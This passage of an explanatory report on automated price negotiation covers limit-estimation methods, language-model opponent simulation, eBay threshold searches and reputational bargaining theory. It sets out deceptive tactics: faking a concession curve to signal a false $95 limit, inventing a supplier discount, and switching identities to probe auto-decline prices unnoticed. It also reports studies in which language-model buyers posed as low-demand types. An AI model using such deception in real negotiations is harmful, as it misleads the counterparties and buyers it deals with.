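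The seller can calculate the limit this precisely only because the buyer's offers contain no noise. If a random dollar raised the buyer's round 2 offer from $52 to $53, the seller would calculate a limit of about $79 from $53 and $58. An offer of $51 would give $175. Early offers give poor estimates because a time-based buyer has barely moved, so a dollar of noise is half of a $2 movement. The same noise affects later estimates much less. Offers of $50, $58 and $81 give a limit of about $98, and $50, $58 and $83 give about $102.

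The formula also produces a limit for a buyer that follows no formula. A person who offered $50, $62 and $68 on a whim in rounds 0, 4 and 8 would appear to have a limit of $70.50. Three offers are just enough to determine the opening, the exponent and the limit, so a fourth is needed to check the result. For example, the curve through offers of $50, $58 and $82 in those rounds passes through $68 in round 6, so a buyer that offered $61 in round 6 is not following the formula.

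The buyer may also be reacting to the seller. If its rule gives a quarter of the weight to matching the seller's concessions dollar for dollar and the rest to time, a seller that keeps conceding will mistake some of the imitation for impatience. To separate the two, the seller can hold its ask at $110 for a few rounds, so that only time moves the buyer's offers, then lower the ask by $10 and check whether the next offer rises by an extra $2.50. The test uses up rounds, and it can still fail if the buyer changes its rule partway through.

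A seller who doesn't know the buyer's deadline can still estimate the exponent and predict the next offer, but its estimate of the limit may be far off. The deadline doesn't affect the exponent, which is calculated from the ratio of two times. It does affect the limit. After offers of $50, $58 and $82, the seller would estimate a limit of $90.50 if it assumed a deadline in round 9, $100 for round 10 and $122 for round 12. In all three cases, it would predict a next offer of $90.50 in round 9.

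The agent-to-agent format from 2026 includes the deadline in every offer, which removes most of the uncertainty about a counterpart's deadline. However, a buyer whose owner needs the item sooner may still have an earlier, private deadline.

### Curve fitting and Bayesian updating

Curve fitting reduces the effect of noise by using every offer. The seller chooses a formula, tries many combinations of limit and β, and keeps the one whose predicted offers have the smallest total squared difference from the offers seen so far. It refits the curve when a new offer arrives. Suppose the buyer offers $53, $58, $67 and $82 in rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8, and two of these offers are a dollar off the true curve. The best fit has an exponent of about 2.02 and a limit just under $100. The $53 offer, which badly distorted the seller's estimate in round 4, now has almost no effect.

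*Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020) briefly surveys estimation methods. Regression is enough when the general formula is known, since only its parameters are missing. When the formula is unknown, researchers have usually trained neural networks on large records of past bids.

Bayesian updating starts from a list of candidate types rather than a single formula. In a popular version, which Chang credits to Zeng and Sycara, the agent lists several hypotheses about the other side's limit, weights each by how well it explains the offers so far, and takes the weighted average as its estimate. Suppose the seller initially considers three types of buyer equally likely and allows for noise with a standard deviation of $3.

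| Latest offer | Limit $70, linear | Limit $100, β = 0.5 | Limit $100, linear | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50, opening | 33% | 33% | 33% | $90 |
| $58, round 4 | 50% | 50% | almost 0 | $85 |
| $68, round 6 | 12% | 88% | almost 0 | $96 |
| $82, round 8 | almost 0 | almost 100% | almost 0 | $100 |

The buyer's $58 offer in round 4 rules out one of the three types but fits both of the others, a linear buyer with a limit of $70 and a β = 0.5 buyer with a limit of $100. Their later offers differ, and by round 8 the seller is nearly certain which type it faces.

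The calculation can also assign a probability of nearly 1 to one of the three types when none of them is right. Suppose the buyer has β = 0.5 and a limit of $85, so that it offers $55.60, $62.60 and $72.40 in the same rounds. The calculation puts the probability of a $70 limit at about 99 per cent, although the buyer has already offered more than $70. Including more candidate types helps, and so does giving zero probability to any limit below an offer the buyer has made. A buyer that knows which types the seller expects can also mislead the seller by making offers that fit the wrong type.

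### Gaussian-process regression

Gaussian-process regression does without a formula. It assumes only that offers close together in time tend to be similar, and it works out how uncertain each forecast is:

1. The seller states a starting guess for every round, say $75 with a standard deviation of $25.
2. It decides how quickly similarity fades with time. In one common choice, offers two rounds apart have a correlation of 0.88, offers four rounds apart 0.61, and offers eight rounds apart 0.14.
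3. It combines the observed offers into a forecast, giving each one a weight that follows from these correlations.
4. It calculates how much of the original uncertainty remains.

After offers of $50, $58 and $82 in rounds 0, 4 and 8, the forecast for round 10 is

75 + 0.18·(50 − 75) − 0.48·(58 − 75) + 1.15·(82 − 75) ≈ $87

with a standard deviation of about $9. The buyer will actually offer $100. The forecast falls short because, with no formula to carry the curve upwards, it drifts back towards the starting guess of $75 as it moves away from the data. The range of two standard deviations, from about $69 to $105, does include the right answer. It also includes prices below the $82 that the buyer has already offered, since the method knows nothing about buyers not retreating.

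Curve fitting is better against a buyer that follows the formula, but the Gaussian process can track a counterpart that obeys no known rule. The width of its range also shows the seller how far to trust the forecast.

### Simulating the counterpart with a language model

A language model can also play the part of the counterpart. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, built an agent that does this for repeated negotiations against the same opponent. At each of its turns, the agent goes through the following steps:

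1. A second language model reads the records of earlier negotiations, summarises how the opponent tends to behave, and takes on its role. Where it is unsure how the opponent would respond, its instructions are to predict the reply that favours the agent, which encourages the agent to try things.
2. The agent comes up with several different strategies, five by default, and turns each into a concrete move.
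3. For each move, it plays out the rest of the negotiation against the simulated opponent.
4. It makes the move that led to the best simulated result.

The idea comes from fictitious play, a learning process in game theory in which a player assumes that its opponent will act as it has on average so far and chooses the best response. Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how far an inaccurate simulation can misjudge the value of a plan. Rewards are scaled from 0 to 1, and the error on each opponent turn is the largest gap between the real and simulated probabilities of any set of replies. The simulated value of a plan can then be wrong by at most the sum of those errors over the opponent's remaining turns. With four turns left and an error of 0.05 on each, the value could be off by 0.2, or $8 of the $40 surplus in the running example.

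In the price game, the seller's cost was 43 and the buyer's budget was 63. The opponent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a memory of previous rounds. The table shows the improvement over the same model without the simulation, on the study's own scoring scale.

| Model | Gain as buyer | Gain as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 ± 1.5 | 2.8 ± 2.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | 4.8 ± 1.7 | 14.7 ± 3.1 |
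| Qwen3 | 10.0 ± 2.0 | 18.5 ± 2.5 |

Claude's gains are small relative to their margins of error, while Qwen3's are large in both roles. The improvement persisted when the researchers drew a new seller cost for each negotiation, so the simulation must have captured something about the seller's behaviour beyond its cost.

Memory alone had much less effect. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times in a row, each with the record of all previous talks, their results mostly stayed the same. Models given extra thinking time sometimes did worse than the plain version. The agents could also send free text, so the simulator had more to imitate and more room for error than in an offer-only protocol.

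### Searching for an automatic price

Some agents use fixed thresholds and have no concession curve to estimate. On eBay, a seller can set one price above which the site automatically accepts an offer and another below which it declines. Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich (2025) found in *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* that 62 per cent of sellers set neither price, 17 per cent set only the decline price, 5.4 per cent only the acceptance price, and 15.7 per cent both.

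A buyer can easily find a fixed price of this kind by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. Suppose a seller's software declines every offer below $77 and passes the rest to its owner, and the buyer knows only that the cut-off is between $60 and $100.

| Offer | Declined at once? | Cut-off must lie between |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | no | $60 and $80 |
| $70 | yes | $70 and $80 |
| $75 | yes | $75 and $80 |
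| $77.50 | no | $75 and $77.50 |
| $76.25 | yes | $76.25 and $77.50 |
| $76.88 | yes | $76.88 and $77.50 |

If each offer halves the range, six offers reduce a range of $40 to about 62 cents. The three offers that eBay allows each side in an exchange would reduce it to $5. A buyer with a second account can continue where the first left off. The new identity also keeps the seller from noticing that one person has sent a suspicious series of offers, which is why identity checks matter as a defence.

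The search is harder when the software automatically accepts offers at or above a set price, because the first accepted offer closes the deal and ends the search. If that price is $77, a buyer that starts by halving the price range pays $80. It does better to start at $60 and raise its offer in small steps, switching identities every three offers, until the software accepts. Halving makes sense again for a buyer with a large order, who can buy one unit at $80 and another at $77.50 to get the remaining thousand at $77.

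A seller can also use new identities against time-based agents. If a buyer agent restarts its concession curve for every counterpart, a seller can see the whole curve by sitting through ten rounds without agreeing. The buyer's last offer is its limit, so the seller doesn't need to estimate it. The seller can then return under another name, having lost only time, provided that the buyer still wants the item.

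### Reply times

How long a person takes to refuse an offer can also reveal how close it was to being acceptable. Psychologists often model a quick decision as a process in which evidence for and against builds up until it reaches a boundary. When an offer is clearly bad, the evidence points one way and reaches the boundary quickly, so people refuse it faster than an offer that is nearly good enough.

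Konovalov and Krajbich (2023), in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, tested whether the time a buyer takes to refuse an offer reveals the buyer's value for the item. In their laboratory bargaining experiments, a seller named a price, and a buyer who refused it received a second, final price. Buyers who valued the item at 60 took longer on average to refuse a price of 40 than buyers who valued it at 50. When sellers could see the delay, they cut their price by less after a slow refusal. Buyers who knew that the seller was watching answered faster, but their response times still depended on how much they gave up by refusing. People who decide faster also make more mistakes.

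Cotet and colleagues studied response times in real eBay trades, where answers take hours, using 1.02 million exchanges from records that Backus and colleagues had made public. As offers rose from 20 to 100 per cent of the list price, the median time to accept one fell from 2 hours to 0.8. As offers rose from nothing to 70 per cent of the list price, the median time to reject one increased from 1.3 to 1.8 hours. Sellers who took longer to reject a first offer were more likely to accept the buyer's second, even after allowing for its size.

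Those records can't rule out that some hidden trait of sellers affects both the offers they get and how fast they reply. So the researchers also acted as buyers, making 3,586 offers of varying size on trading cards, mostly priced between $10 and $20. Sellers again accepted better offers faster. They were also slower to reject better offers, but that difference was statistically significant only when the researchers counted expired offers as very slow rejections.

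Sellers' tendency to take longer to reject better offers is reliable across a million exchanges but weak in any single one. It is unlikely to help a buyer much against one particular seller. Among sellers with at least 50 acceptances or rejections in the records, only 53 per cent took longer to reject better offers, barely more than chance would produce.

Human buyers were less likely to make a second offer after a slow rejection, even though they had a better chance of success then. This went against the researchers' prediction, according to *Response time in negotiation on eBay*, a summary of the work. The researchers counted automatic settings and left out every reply that took less than ten seconds, although a trade news report, ChannelX's *How to get better deals in eBay best offer bargaining?*, objected that they had missed the instant replies these settings produce. Those instant replies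 are still useful to a buyer, because a refusal that arrives within a second or so almost certainly came from software, which means that there is a fixed price to search for.

Neither study tested software agents. An agent that runs a formula takes the same few milliseconds to answer every offer, so a counterpart learns nothing from its timing. A language model that reasons at length before answering might take longer over close decisions, much as people do, and a software counterpart could measure the difference more precisely than a person could. Sending every reply at a fixed interval after the offer arrives would hide the difference.

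### What learned models gain

An agent can also learn to exploit a counterpart without explicitly estimating the counterpart's limit. Chang trained neural networks by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn higher rewards. One network decided whether to accept an offer, and another chose the counter-offer. Their only inputs were the opponent's latest offer and the round number. Each negotiation covered three issues and lasted at most 20 rounds, and the agent received a penalty if the two sides failed to agree.

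When the opponent concedes over time and the pie keeps its value, the best policy is to wait until the last possible moment. The agent learned most of this by waiting longer and longer until it ran into the deadline and took the penalty, then settling a little earlier. Its offer network ended talks after an average of 15.1 rounds against a linear opponent and 16.9 against a Boulware one with β = 0.3. It obtained about 84 per cent of the value it would have had if the opponent had conceded everything.

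Chang also worked out the best round to stop when the value of a deal shrinks by a factor d each round and the opponent would eventually concede everything. This is round −1/(β·ln d), or the deadline if that comes first. If the opponent concedes linearly and the value falls by 10 per cent a round, the best time to stop is between rounds 9 and 10.

These opponents were easy to exploit because their limits let them concede the whole pie by round 20. The result still shows that an agent can profit from an opponent's concession formula without knowing it, but the agent needs practice. Chang's networks trained for thousands of rounds against the kind of agent they would face. Against tit-for-tat opponents, the same method produced cooperation and fairer deals, since waiting would not bring a concession.

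Human bargainers are a harder and more valuable target. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Green and Plunkett (2023) train an agent to bargain on eBay. Reinforcement learning needs millions of attempts, more than they could make with real offers, so they trained a neural network on eBay records to predict when buyers arrive, what they offer and how sellers respond. The agent then practised on the simulated buyers and sellers.

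The trained agent did better than people as both buyer and seller. *The Science of the Deal* (2022), the original paper on the agent, reports that as a buyer it starts lower than human buyers and bargains longer. As a seller, it treats an offer as a signal of how much the buyer would pay and how desirable the item is, a signal human sellers ignore. Simple tactics copied from the agent were enough to outperform people, buying more items at lower prices and selling more at higher prices.

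The seller's main tactic is to reject most first offers, especially generous ones, because a buyer who asks for only a small discount would probably pay the full price. Green and Plunkett explain that the rejection makes the list price look firm, and many buyers then pay it. Suppose the seller in the running example lists at $90, and one buyer offers $85 and another $55. The agent refuses the $85, which a person might gladly accept, because it expects that buyer to come back with $90. The seller gains partly by reading the buyer correctly and partly by suggesting that the price is fixed when it may not be.

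Green and Plunkett acknowledge weaknesses in training in a simulation. The eBay records show whether a message came with an offer but not what it said, so the model can't distinguish a kind note from a rude one. People never offer $0, so the simulator can't reliably predict the response to such an offer, and the researchers had to restrict the agent to offers that are common in the data. That restriction works because eBay negotiations are short. In a ten-round negotiation, a learning agent would soon reach sequences of offers that no person had ever produced, and the simulator's predictions for them could be badly wrong.

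### Accurate beliefs and poor bargains

Language models are good at working out what the other side wants, but Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that they mostly don't gain from it. Two copies of Qwen3 negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery time, model, colour and warranty. Each side had private weights for how much each term mattered. In some conditions the buyer, the seller or both also received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations.

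The researchers then read the models' written reasoning to see what the models believed about each other. Agents with the list identified the other side's priorities early, and by the middle of the talks the buyers among them were right more than 70 per cent of the time. Even agents without the list did better than chance.

The information helped the wrong side. Scores run from 0, where a party would rather walk away, to 1, its ideal deal.

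| Who had the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, but the seller's loss is less than twice its own and could be partly chance. Either way, the seller did not benefit from the information. It tended to use the priorities to work out what the buyer would like and then concede it. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got no more for the car than sellers who kept theirs, and the average difference was less than $1,000.

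The final price followed the first price proposed far more closely than it followed either side's weights. Cosentino and colleagues also tried requiring each agent to state, before every offer, what it would give up and what it wanted in return. Individual offers became easier to understand, but deals were no more efficient, and among informed agents the share of talks that failed rose from 13 to 20 per cent.

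This evidence is a limited guide to bargaining over a single price, because the agents learned each other's priorities, not each other's limits. Using priorities well requires trades across several terms over several turns, while a seller who knows that a buyer's limit is $100 can ask for about $95 and stay there. Cosentino and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models did exploit private information when only a price was at stake.

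The results also fit better with those of Liu and colleagues than they may appear to. The simulation method plays out each move and picks the best by comparing outcomes, so it doesn't rely on the model to turn its beliefs into a good move, which is the step that Cosentino and colleagues found missing. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may manage that step without help. Conventional programs don't have this problem, because once a program has calculated that the buyer's limit is $100, one more line of code sets the price it will hold out for.

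## Offer sequences that signal a false limit

A buyer can estimate a seller's limit from the seller's offers. A seller that knows how buyers do this can choose offers that make the estimate wrong.

### Why shrinking concessions look like a limit

Suppose a seller asks $130, then $112.50, $103.75 and $99.38. Its concessions are $17.50, $8.75 and $4.37, each half the one before. If the pattern continues, the seller will concede about another $4.37 in total, and its asks will approach $95. Many people would guess a similar limit without doing the arithmetic.

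The guess is sensible if the seller's cost really is $95, because each dollar conceded is a larger share of the remaining profit as the ask approaches $95. A $5 concession takes a seventh of the seller's profit at an ask of $130 and all of it at $100.

But the size of a concession doesn't have to depend on the seller's cost. A seller with a cost of $60 can halve its concessions too and stop near $95. Small concessions can also mislead a seller about an honest buyer. The Boulware buyer with β = 0.2 has moved only $1.60 by round 5 because the deadline is far away, and it can still concede another $48.40.

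### A false curve

A buyer that fits a curve to all of the seller's offers avoids that mistake, but the seller can fake a whole curve as easily as a few small steps. The seller in the running example has a cost of $60. It opens at $130 and follows an ordinary time-based rule with β = 0.5, except that it puts $95 where its cost should be:

ask(t) = 130 − 35·(t/10)²

| Round | Ask on the honest curve, ending at $60 | Ask on the false curve, ending at $95 |
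|---|---|---|
| 0 | $130.00 | $130.00 |
| 4 | $118.80 | $124.40 |
| 6 | $104.80 | $117.40 |
| 8 | $85.20 | $107.60 |
| 10 | $60.00 | $95.00 |

Working backwards as before from the asks in rounds 4 and 8, the buyer finds an exponent of 2 and $35 of room, so it estimates the limit at exactly $95. Checking this against another offer doesn't reveal that the limit is false, because the $117.40 ask in round 6 also lies on the curve. A perfect fit shows that the seller follows a formula of this kind, but not that the limit in the formula is the seller's cost.

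A buyer with a limit of $100 now believes that only $5 separates the two limits. If it aims for the middle of that range, it offers $97.50 and thinks the deal is fair. The seller makes $37.50 instead of the $20 it would have made from an even split of the real surplus.

### What the bluff costs

If the buyer's true limit is $90, the same bluff ends in an impasse. The two sides could have traded at any price between $60 and $90, so when the seller holds at $95, they lose a combined gain of $30.

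Whether the bluff is worth the risk depends on how much the seller knows about the buyer's limit. Suppose the seller thinks the limit is either $100 or $90. Splitting the surplus evenly would bring the seller $20 in the first case and $15 in the second. Holding at $95 would bring it $35 in the first case and nothing in the second. The seller therefore gains on average from bluffing if the chance that the limit is $100 is more than one half. At exactly one half, the seller expects $17.50 either way, but the bluff cuts the buyer's expected gain from $17.50 to $2.50.

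A seller can bluff about its minimum price more safely if it first estimates the buyer's limit. If it knows the buyer will pay at most $100, it can avoid setting its false minimum above that.

The seller could also retreat at the last moment and accept a lower price, such as $88. In free text it could explain the change by inventing a discount from its supplier. A structured protocol has no field for an excuse, so going below $95 shows that $95 was not the limit. If the seller retreats regularly, buyers who deal with it again will learn to wait. A false limit is useful only while the buyer thinks the seller will stick to it, and a seller with a cost of $60 gains more by accepting $88 than by losing the sale.

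### Imitating a party that never gives way

Economists have studied why anyone should believe such a threat. In bargaining theory, a commitment type is a party that always demands the same terms and never gives way. In a 1991 model by Roger Myerson, two players alternate offers without a deadline, and one of them has a small chance of being a commitment type that insists on a certain share. If both players are patient, that player can expect to get nearly all of that share, because a flexible player can behave exactly like a commitment type.

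*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) allows for stubborn types on both sides. Each party announces a demand, and if the demands are incompatible, each waits for the other to give in. Levin (2006) compares this to a war of attrition in lecture notes on the model. In earlier theories of bargaining with private information, the outcome depended heavily on who made the offers and how much time passed between them. Abreu and Gul proved that these details don't matter once the parties have taken their positions, as long as both can make offers frequently. A platform therefore can't expect to remove this kind of standoff by changing the order of moves.

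### The concession rate

Party 1 demands a share α₁ of the surplus, and party 2 demands a share α₂. The demands are incompatible, so together they exceed 1. Party 2's discount rate, r₂, measures how fast a deal loses value to party 2 over time. The concession rate λ₁ is party 2's estimate of the chance per unit of time that party 1 gives way. Party 2 doesn't know whether party 1 is flexible or a commitment type, so λ₁ averages over both possibilities.

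Party 2 can give way now or wait a little longer:

1. If it gives way, it gets what party 1's demand leaves over, 1 − α₁.
2. Waiting for a short time costs it r₂(1 − α₁) per unit of time, because it receives that amount later.
3. While it waits, party 1 may give way, at rate λ₁. Party 2 would then get α₂ instead of 1 − α₁, a gain of α₁ + α₂ − 1.

In equilibrium, a flexible party 2 must be indifferent between the two. If waiting were better, it would never give way, and party 1 would have no reason to hold out. If giving way were better, it would do so at once. Setting the cost of waiting equal to the expected gain gives

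λ₁(α₁ + α₂ − 1) = r₂(1 − α₁)

λ₁ = r₂(1 − α₁)/(α₁ + α₂ − 1)

Party 1's rate depends on party 2's impatience because party 1 has to give way just often enough to keep party 2 waiting. Swapping the subscripts gives party 2's rate.

### A worked standoff

Suppose the buyer and the seller both demand 60 per cent of the $40 surplus, or $24 each. The buyer insists on a price of $76 and the seller on $84. Both have a discount rate of 0.1 a day, so a deal loses about a tenth of its value each day. Then

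λ = 0.1 × 0.4/(0.6 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.2

Each side gives way at a rate of 0.2 a day. At this rate, the cost of waiting a day equals the expected gain. Giving way brings $16, so a day's wait costs $1.60, and a 20 per cent chance of getting $8 more is also worth $1.60.

Suppose the buyer has a 5 per cent chance of being a commitment type and the seller a 1 per cent chance. Each day a party holds out, the other becomes more convinced that it will never give way. At a concession rate of 0.2, this belief grows in proportion to e^(0.2t). The seller's belief that the buyer is committed rises from 5 to 100 per cent in about 15 days. By then, the buyer's belief that the seller is committed would have reached only 20 per cent.

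That can't happen in equilibrium. On day 15, a flexible seller would be certain that the buyer will never give way, and would give way immediately. A flexible buyer would see this coming and would hold out shortly before day 15 instead of continuing to concede at the usual rate. The two beliefs must therefore reach 100 per cent together, and the seller has to make up the difference at the start. It does so by giving way at once with probability

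1 − 0.01/0.05 = 80 per cent

Out of 100 such sellers, one is a commitment type and 99 are flexible. Eighty of the flexible sellers concede immediately. One of the remaining 20 is committed, which is 5 per cent, the same as for the buyer. From then on the two sides are evenly matched, and the standoff lasts another two and a half days on average.

The buyer expects 0.8 × $24 + 0.2 × $16 = $22.40, and the seller expects $16. The buyer's four extra percentage points of reputation raise its expected payoff by $6.40. With equal reputations, neither side would give way at once, and each would expect only $16, compared with the $20 each would get by splitting the surplus on the first day.

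Demanding more weakens a party's position. If both parties have a 5 per cent chance of being committed, but the seller demands 80 per cent and the buyer 60, the seller's concession rate falls to 0.05 and the buyer's to 0.1. The seller's reputation then grows half as fast as the buyer's, so the seller must concede at once with probability 78 per cent. The seller still expects $16, while the buyer now expects about $20.40. Pei and Vairo (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, describe this as a trade-off between demanding more surplus and building a reputation faster.

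Imitating a commitment type passes the disclosure test for manipulation. The seller in this example knows that most buyers who hold out at $76 are bluffing, and knows the exact proportion. It still concedes because it can't tell which ones are bluffing and waiting is costly. The false curve fails the test because it works only on a buyer that believes the fitted limit is real.

### What the theory assumes

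The theory simplifies by assuming that each side knows the other's limit and discount rate, that both know how likely each party is to be a commitment type, and that there is no deadline. It also assumes that each commitment type sticks to one demand forever, whereas the seller on the false curve lowers its ask every round. Abreu and Pearce, in *A Behavioral Model of Bargaining with Endogenous Types*, come closer to the false curve by studying types who concede, but more slowly than the average person. In their model, flexible players time their concessions to encourage the other side to concede in return.

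Abreu and Gul also show that delay disappears as stubborn types become very rare. If there are also many kinds of stubborn type, patience decides the outcome, and the parties' shares are inversely proportional to their discount rates. A party that loses value half as fast as the other gets two thirds of the surplus.

Stubborn types may not be rare among software agents. A program with a fixed price that nobody can change during the talks is a commitment type, and no one would call it irrational. About a third of the eBay sellers studied by Cotet and colleagues had software decline every offer below a set price. If a seller with a one-in-three chance of being committed faced a buyer with a 1 per cent chance, and both demanded 60 per cent, the buyer would concede at once about 97 per cent of the time. An owner of flexible software therefore gains by making it look like a fixed-price program,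 and the imitation is believable because some sellers really do have fixed prices.

### Laboratory tests

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer, 2015), which shares its title with the original paper, reports the main laboratory test. Subjects made demands and, if these were incompatible, waited for each other to concede. The experimenters introduced stubborn players so that the others would have someone to imitate.

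The results supported the theory's main idea. Subjects copied the demands of the stubborn types, as flexible players should. Some made first demands that gave a stubborn opponent what it wanted, a behavior the experimenters had not built in.

The numerical predictions were less accurate. Subjects made aggressive demands more often than predicted, and their conflicts lasted longer. One explanation is that people are more stubborn than the experiment's design implied, or expect others to be. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026) interpret the results this way in *Reputational Spillovers* and cite similar evidence from eBay, where only about a third of negotiations end in immediate agreement. If they are right, predictions that treat stubbornness as vanishingly rare will underestimate how many deals people lose or delay by holding out.

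### One reputation, several counterparts

A seller agent often bargains with several buyers at once. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser analyse a player that bargains with two others, each of whom can see every concession. The player is either flexible with both or stubborn with both. If it concedes to one, the other learns that it is flexible, and it has to concede to them as well.

Suppose a seller bargains over $40 with each of two buyers, and everyone demands 60 per cent. The strong buyer has a 5 per cent chance of being committed, the seller 2 per cent and the weak buyer 1 per cent. The discount rate is again 0.1 a day.

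| | Separate, private talks | Talks that both buyers can see |
|---|---|---|
| Seller gives way at once to the strong buyer | 60% | 11% |
| Weak buyer gives way at once to the seller | 50% | 0% |
| Seller gives way at once to the weak buyer | 0% | 11% |
| Seller's total expected profit | $36 | $32 |

The seller now loses two deals by giving way, so the weak buyer has to concede at twice the usual rate to keep the seller waiting. The weak buyer's reputation therefore grows faster, and the buyer no longer needs to give way at the start. The seller loses the advantage it would have had in private.

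Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser prove that the player in the middle never does better in public than in private, and does worse when its reputation lies between those of its two counterparts, as here. An agent that pretends to have a $95 limit with one buyer while selling to another at $75 faces a simpler version of this problem if both buyers can see the prices.

### Pooling and separation

The limits in these models are common knowledge. When a seller's cost is private, the buyer has to work out which sellers would make a given offer. Sellers with different costs pool if they make the same offers and separate if they don't.

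The false curve is designed to match the offers of an honest seller with a cost of $95, which would also ask $130, $124.40 and $107.60 under the same rule. The buyer can't tell from the offers which seller it faces, however precisely it fits the curve. It can only estimate the odds from how common each kind of seller is. Suppose 20 per cent of sellers have a cost of $95 and the rest have a cost of $60. If all the low-cost sellers use the false curve, a seller on that curve has a 20 per cent chance of being honest. If only a quarter of them use it, the chance is 50 per cent.

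Honest sellers can set themselves apart only by doing something that would hurt a low-cost seller more. Refusing a price can do this. Pei and Vairo study a seller whose cost is either high or low and a buyer who makes the first offer. If the buyer offers a price between the two costs, a high-cost seller would lose money by accepting, so it can credibly refuse forever, and a low-cost seller would like to copy it.

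Pei and Vairo show that in equilibrium the high-cost seller then demands the entire surplus and the low-cost seller demands less. The low-cost seller doesn't make the higher demand because doing so delays trade. Suppose the buyer's limit is $100 and the sellers' costs are $60 and $95. The low-cost seller can sell at $80 today and make $20, or demand $100 and make $40 after a delay. At a discount rate of 0.1 a day, a delay of about seven days halves the value of that $40 to about $20, so the low-cost seller gains nothing by demanding $100. The same delay reduces the value of the high-cost seller's $5 profit by only about $2.50.

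Instead of separating the sellers, the buyer could offer about $97.50, which both kinds would accept at once, and keep $2.50. If it offers $80, it keeps $20 if a low-cost seller accepts and gets nothing from a high-cost seller. Leaving delay aside, the lower offer is better if more than one seller in eight would accept it. Pei and Vairo find that the lower offer is better only if the gap between the two sellers' costs is large and low-cost sellers are common enough.

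Software agents weaken this mechanism. As Liang and Xu point out, a round between language models takes seconds, so a seller loses almost nothing by refusing for ten rounds. A low-cost seller can therefore hold out as easily as a high-cost one. A real risk of losing the deal can still separate them. If the buyer leaves half the time after a demand of $100, the low-cost seller risks $40 and the high-cost seller $5.

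Evidence can also distinguish sellers with real limits from those without, but being able to produce it isn't always an advantage. In Ekmekci and Zhang (2021), *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities*, a party with a justified demand can take the dispute to a court or arbitrator once it has gathered proof. A party without proof can threaten to do the same and hope that the other side gives in. As time passes without such a challenge, the other side may begin to doubt that the proof exists. The option can therefore slow the growth of a party's reputation, and it never helps that party when justified parties are very rare. A seller agent that could attach an invoice to its offer but doesn't would raise the same doubt.

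### Whether language-model buyers separate

In the supply-chain experiment by Liang and Xu, a buyer that privately expects high demand has a reason to hide it, because the seller could charge more if it knew how much the buyer stood to earn.

High- and low-demand buyers opened by requesting clearly different quantities, close to the efficient 80 and 40 units. The average price they ended up paying hardly differed, at $42.35 a unit for high-demand buyers and $41.30 for low-demand buyers.

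This difference makes sense if a false signal reveals something only when it reduces the value of the deal. By the experiment's formulas, a high-demand buyer and its seller can together earn about $2,160 from an order of 80 units but only $1,200 from an order of 40, so a buyer that pretends to need 40 units gives up nearly half the value. A negotiation over price alone allows only false signals about price, such as pretending to be unable to pay more than $40 a unit, and these lose no value unless the seller walks away.

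High-demand buyers ended up with 7.1 per cent fewer units than the efficient quantity, and 39 per cent of them ordered more than 5 per cent below it. To see whether the under-ordering was deliberate, Liang and Xu had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the buyers' messages and private reasoning and label each turn. On average, high-demand buyers posed as low-demand buyers in 13.8 per cent of their turns, while low-demand buyers posed as high-demand buyers in 1.3 per cent. Low-demand buyers tried to show their true type in 64.7 per cent of their turns, and high-demand buyers in 21.9 per cent.

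The labels depend on one model's reading of another, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the direction is what theory predicts. Stronger models posed more often, in 11.1 per cent of turns for the companies' best models and 4.5 per cent for the weakest. Theory also says that high-demand buyers should pose more when delay hurts them more, but they posed less. They posed in 9.2 per cent of turns when they were impatient and the seller was patient, compared with 17.8 per cent when both were patient.

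These buyers could also send messages. For the rerun with numbers only, Liang and Xu report the share of the possible value that the deals captured. This share indirectly shows that high-demand buyers still placed large orders, because they captured 93 per cent of the value and would have captured only about 56 per cent if they had settled for 40 units. The two types therefore still ended up with different quantities when they couldn't send messages, though the figure doesn't show whether their opening offers differed as much.

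### Round-number prices

A signal can separate sellers even if it costs nothing to send, provided the sellers want different things. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (2019), by Matthew Backus, Thomas Blake and Steven Tadelis, reports an example from eBay's Best Offer platform. Items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 5 to 8 per cent lower than items listed at nearby, more precise prices, but the offers arrived 6 to 11 days sooner and the items were 3 to 5 per cent more likely to sell.

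One explanation for round list prices is that a seller in a hurry chooses them to show that it is willing to cut the price. Buyers understand this and make lower offers sooner. A patient seller could also list at $200 instead of $198, but it has no reason to, because it doesn't want lower offers. Buyers can believe the signal because it reveals weakness. A seller that signals a false limit claims strength instead. Every seller would like to do that and can do it easily, so buyers learn very little from the claim.

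The sellers chose their own prices, so those who chose round prices may differ in other ways too. Backus, Blake and Tadelis found similar patterns in house sales, which makes it less likely that the pattern is due to something peculiar to eBay.

Software agents that habitually open at round numbers, like the sellers in the games run by Ríos and colleagues, may send this signal by accident. A human buyer who takes a round price as a sign of haste would then bid lower without good reason. An agent that uses a formula to set an asking price of $124.40 might give the opposite impression, even if its owner is desperate to sell.

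## Deadline brinkmanship

A seller that pretends its limit is $95 can keep up the pretence until the last round, when it must either give way or risk losing a sale it wants. In brinkmanship, an agent deliberately raises the risk of no deal so that the other side gives way first. In 2011, the US Congress argued over the government's borrowing limit until the country was close to default. Brown University's profile *Jack Fanning* traces the economist's interest in bargaining to that standoff.

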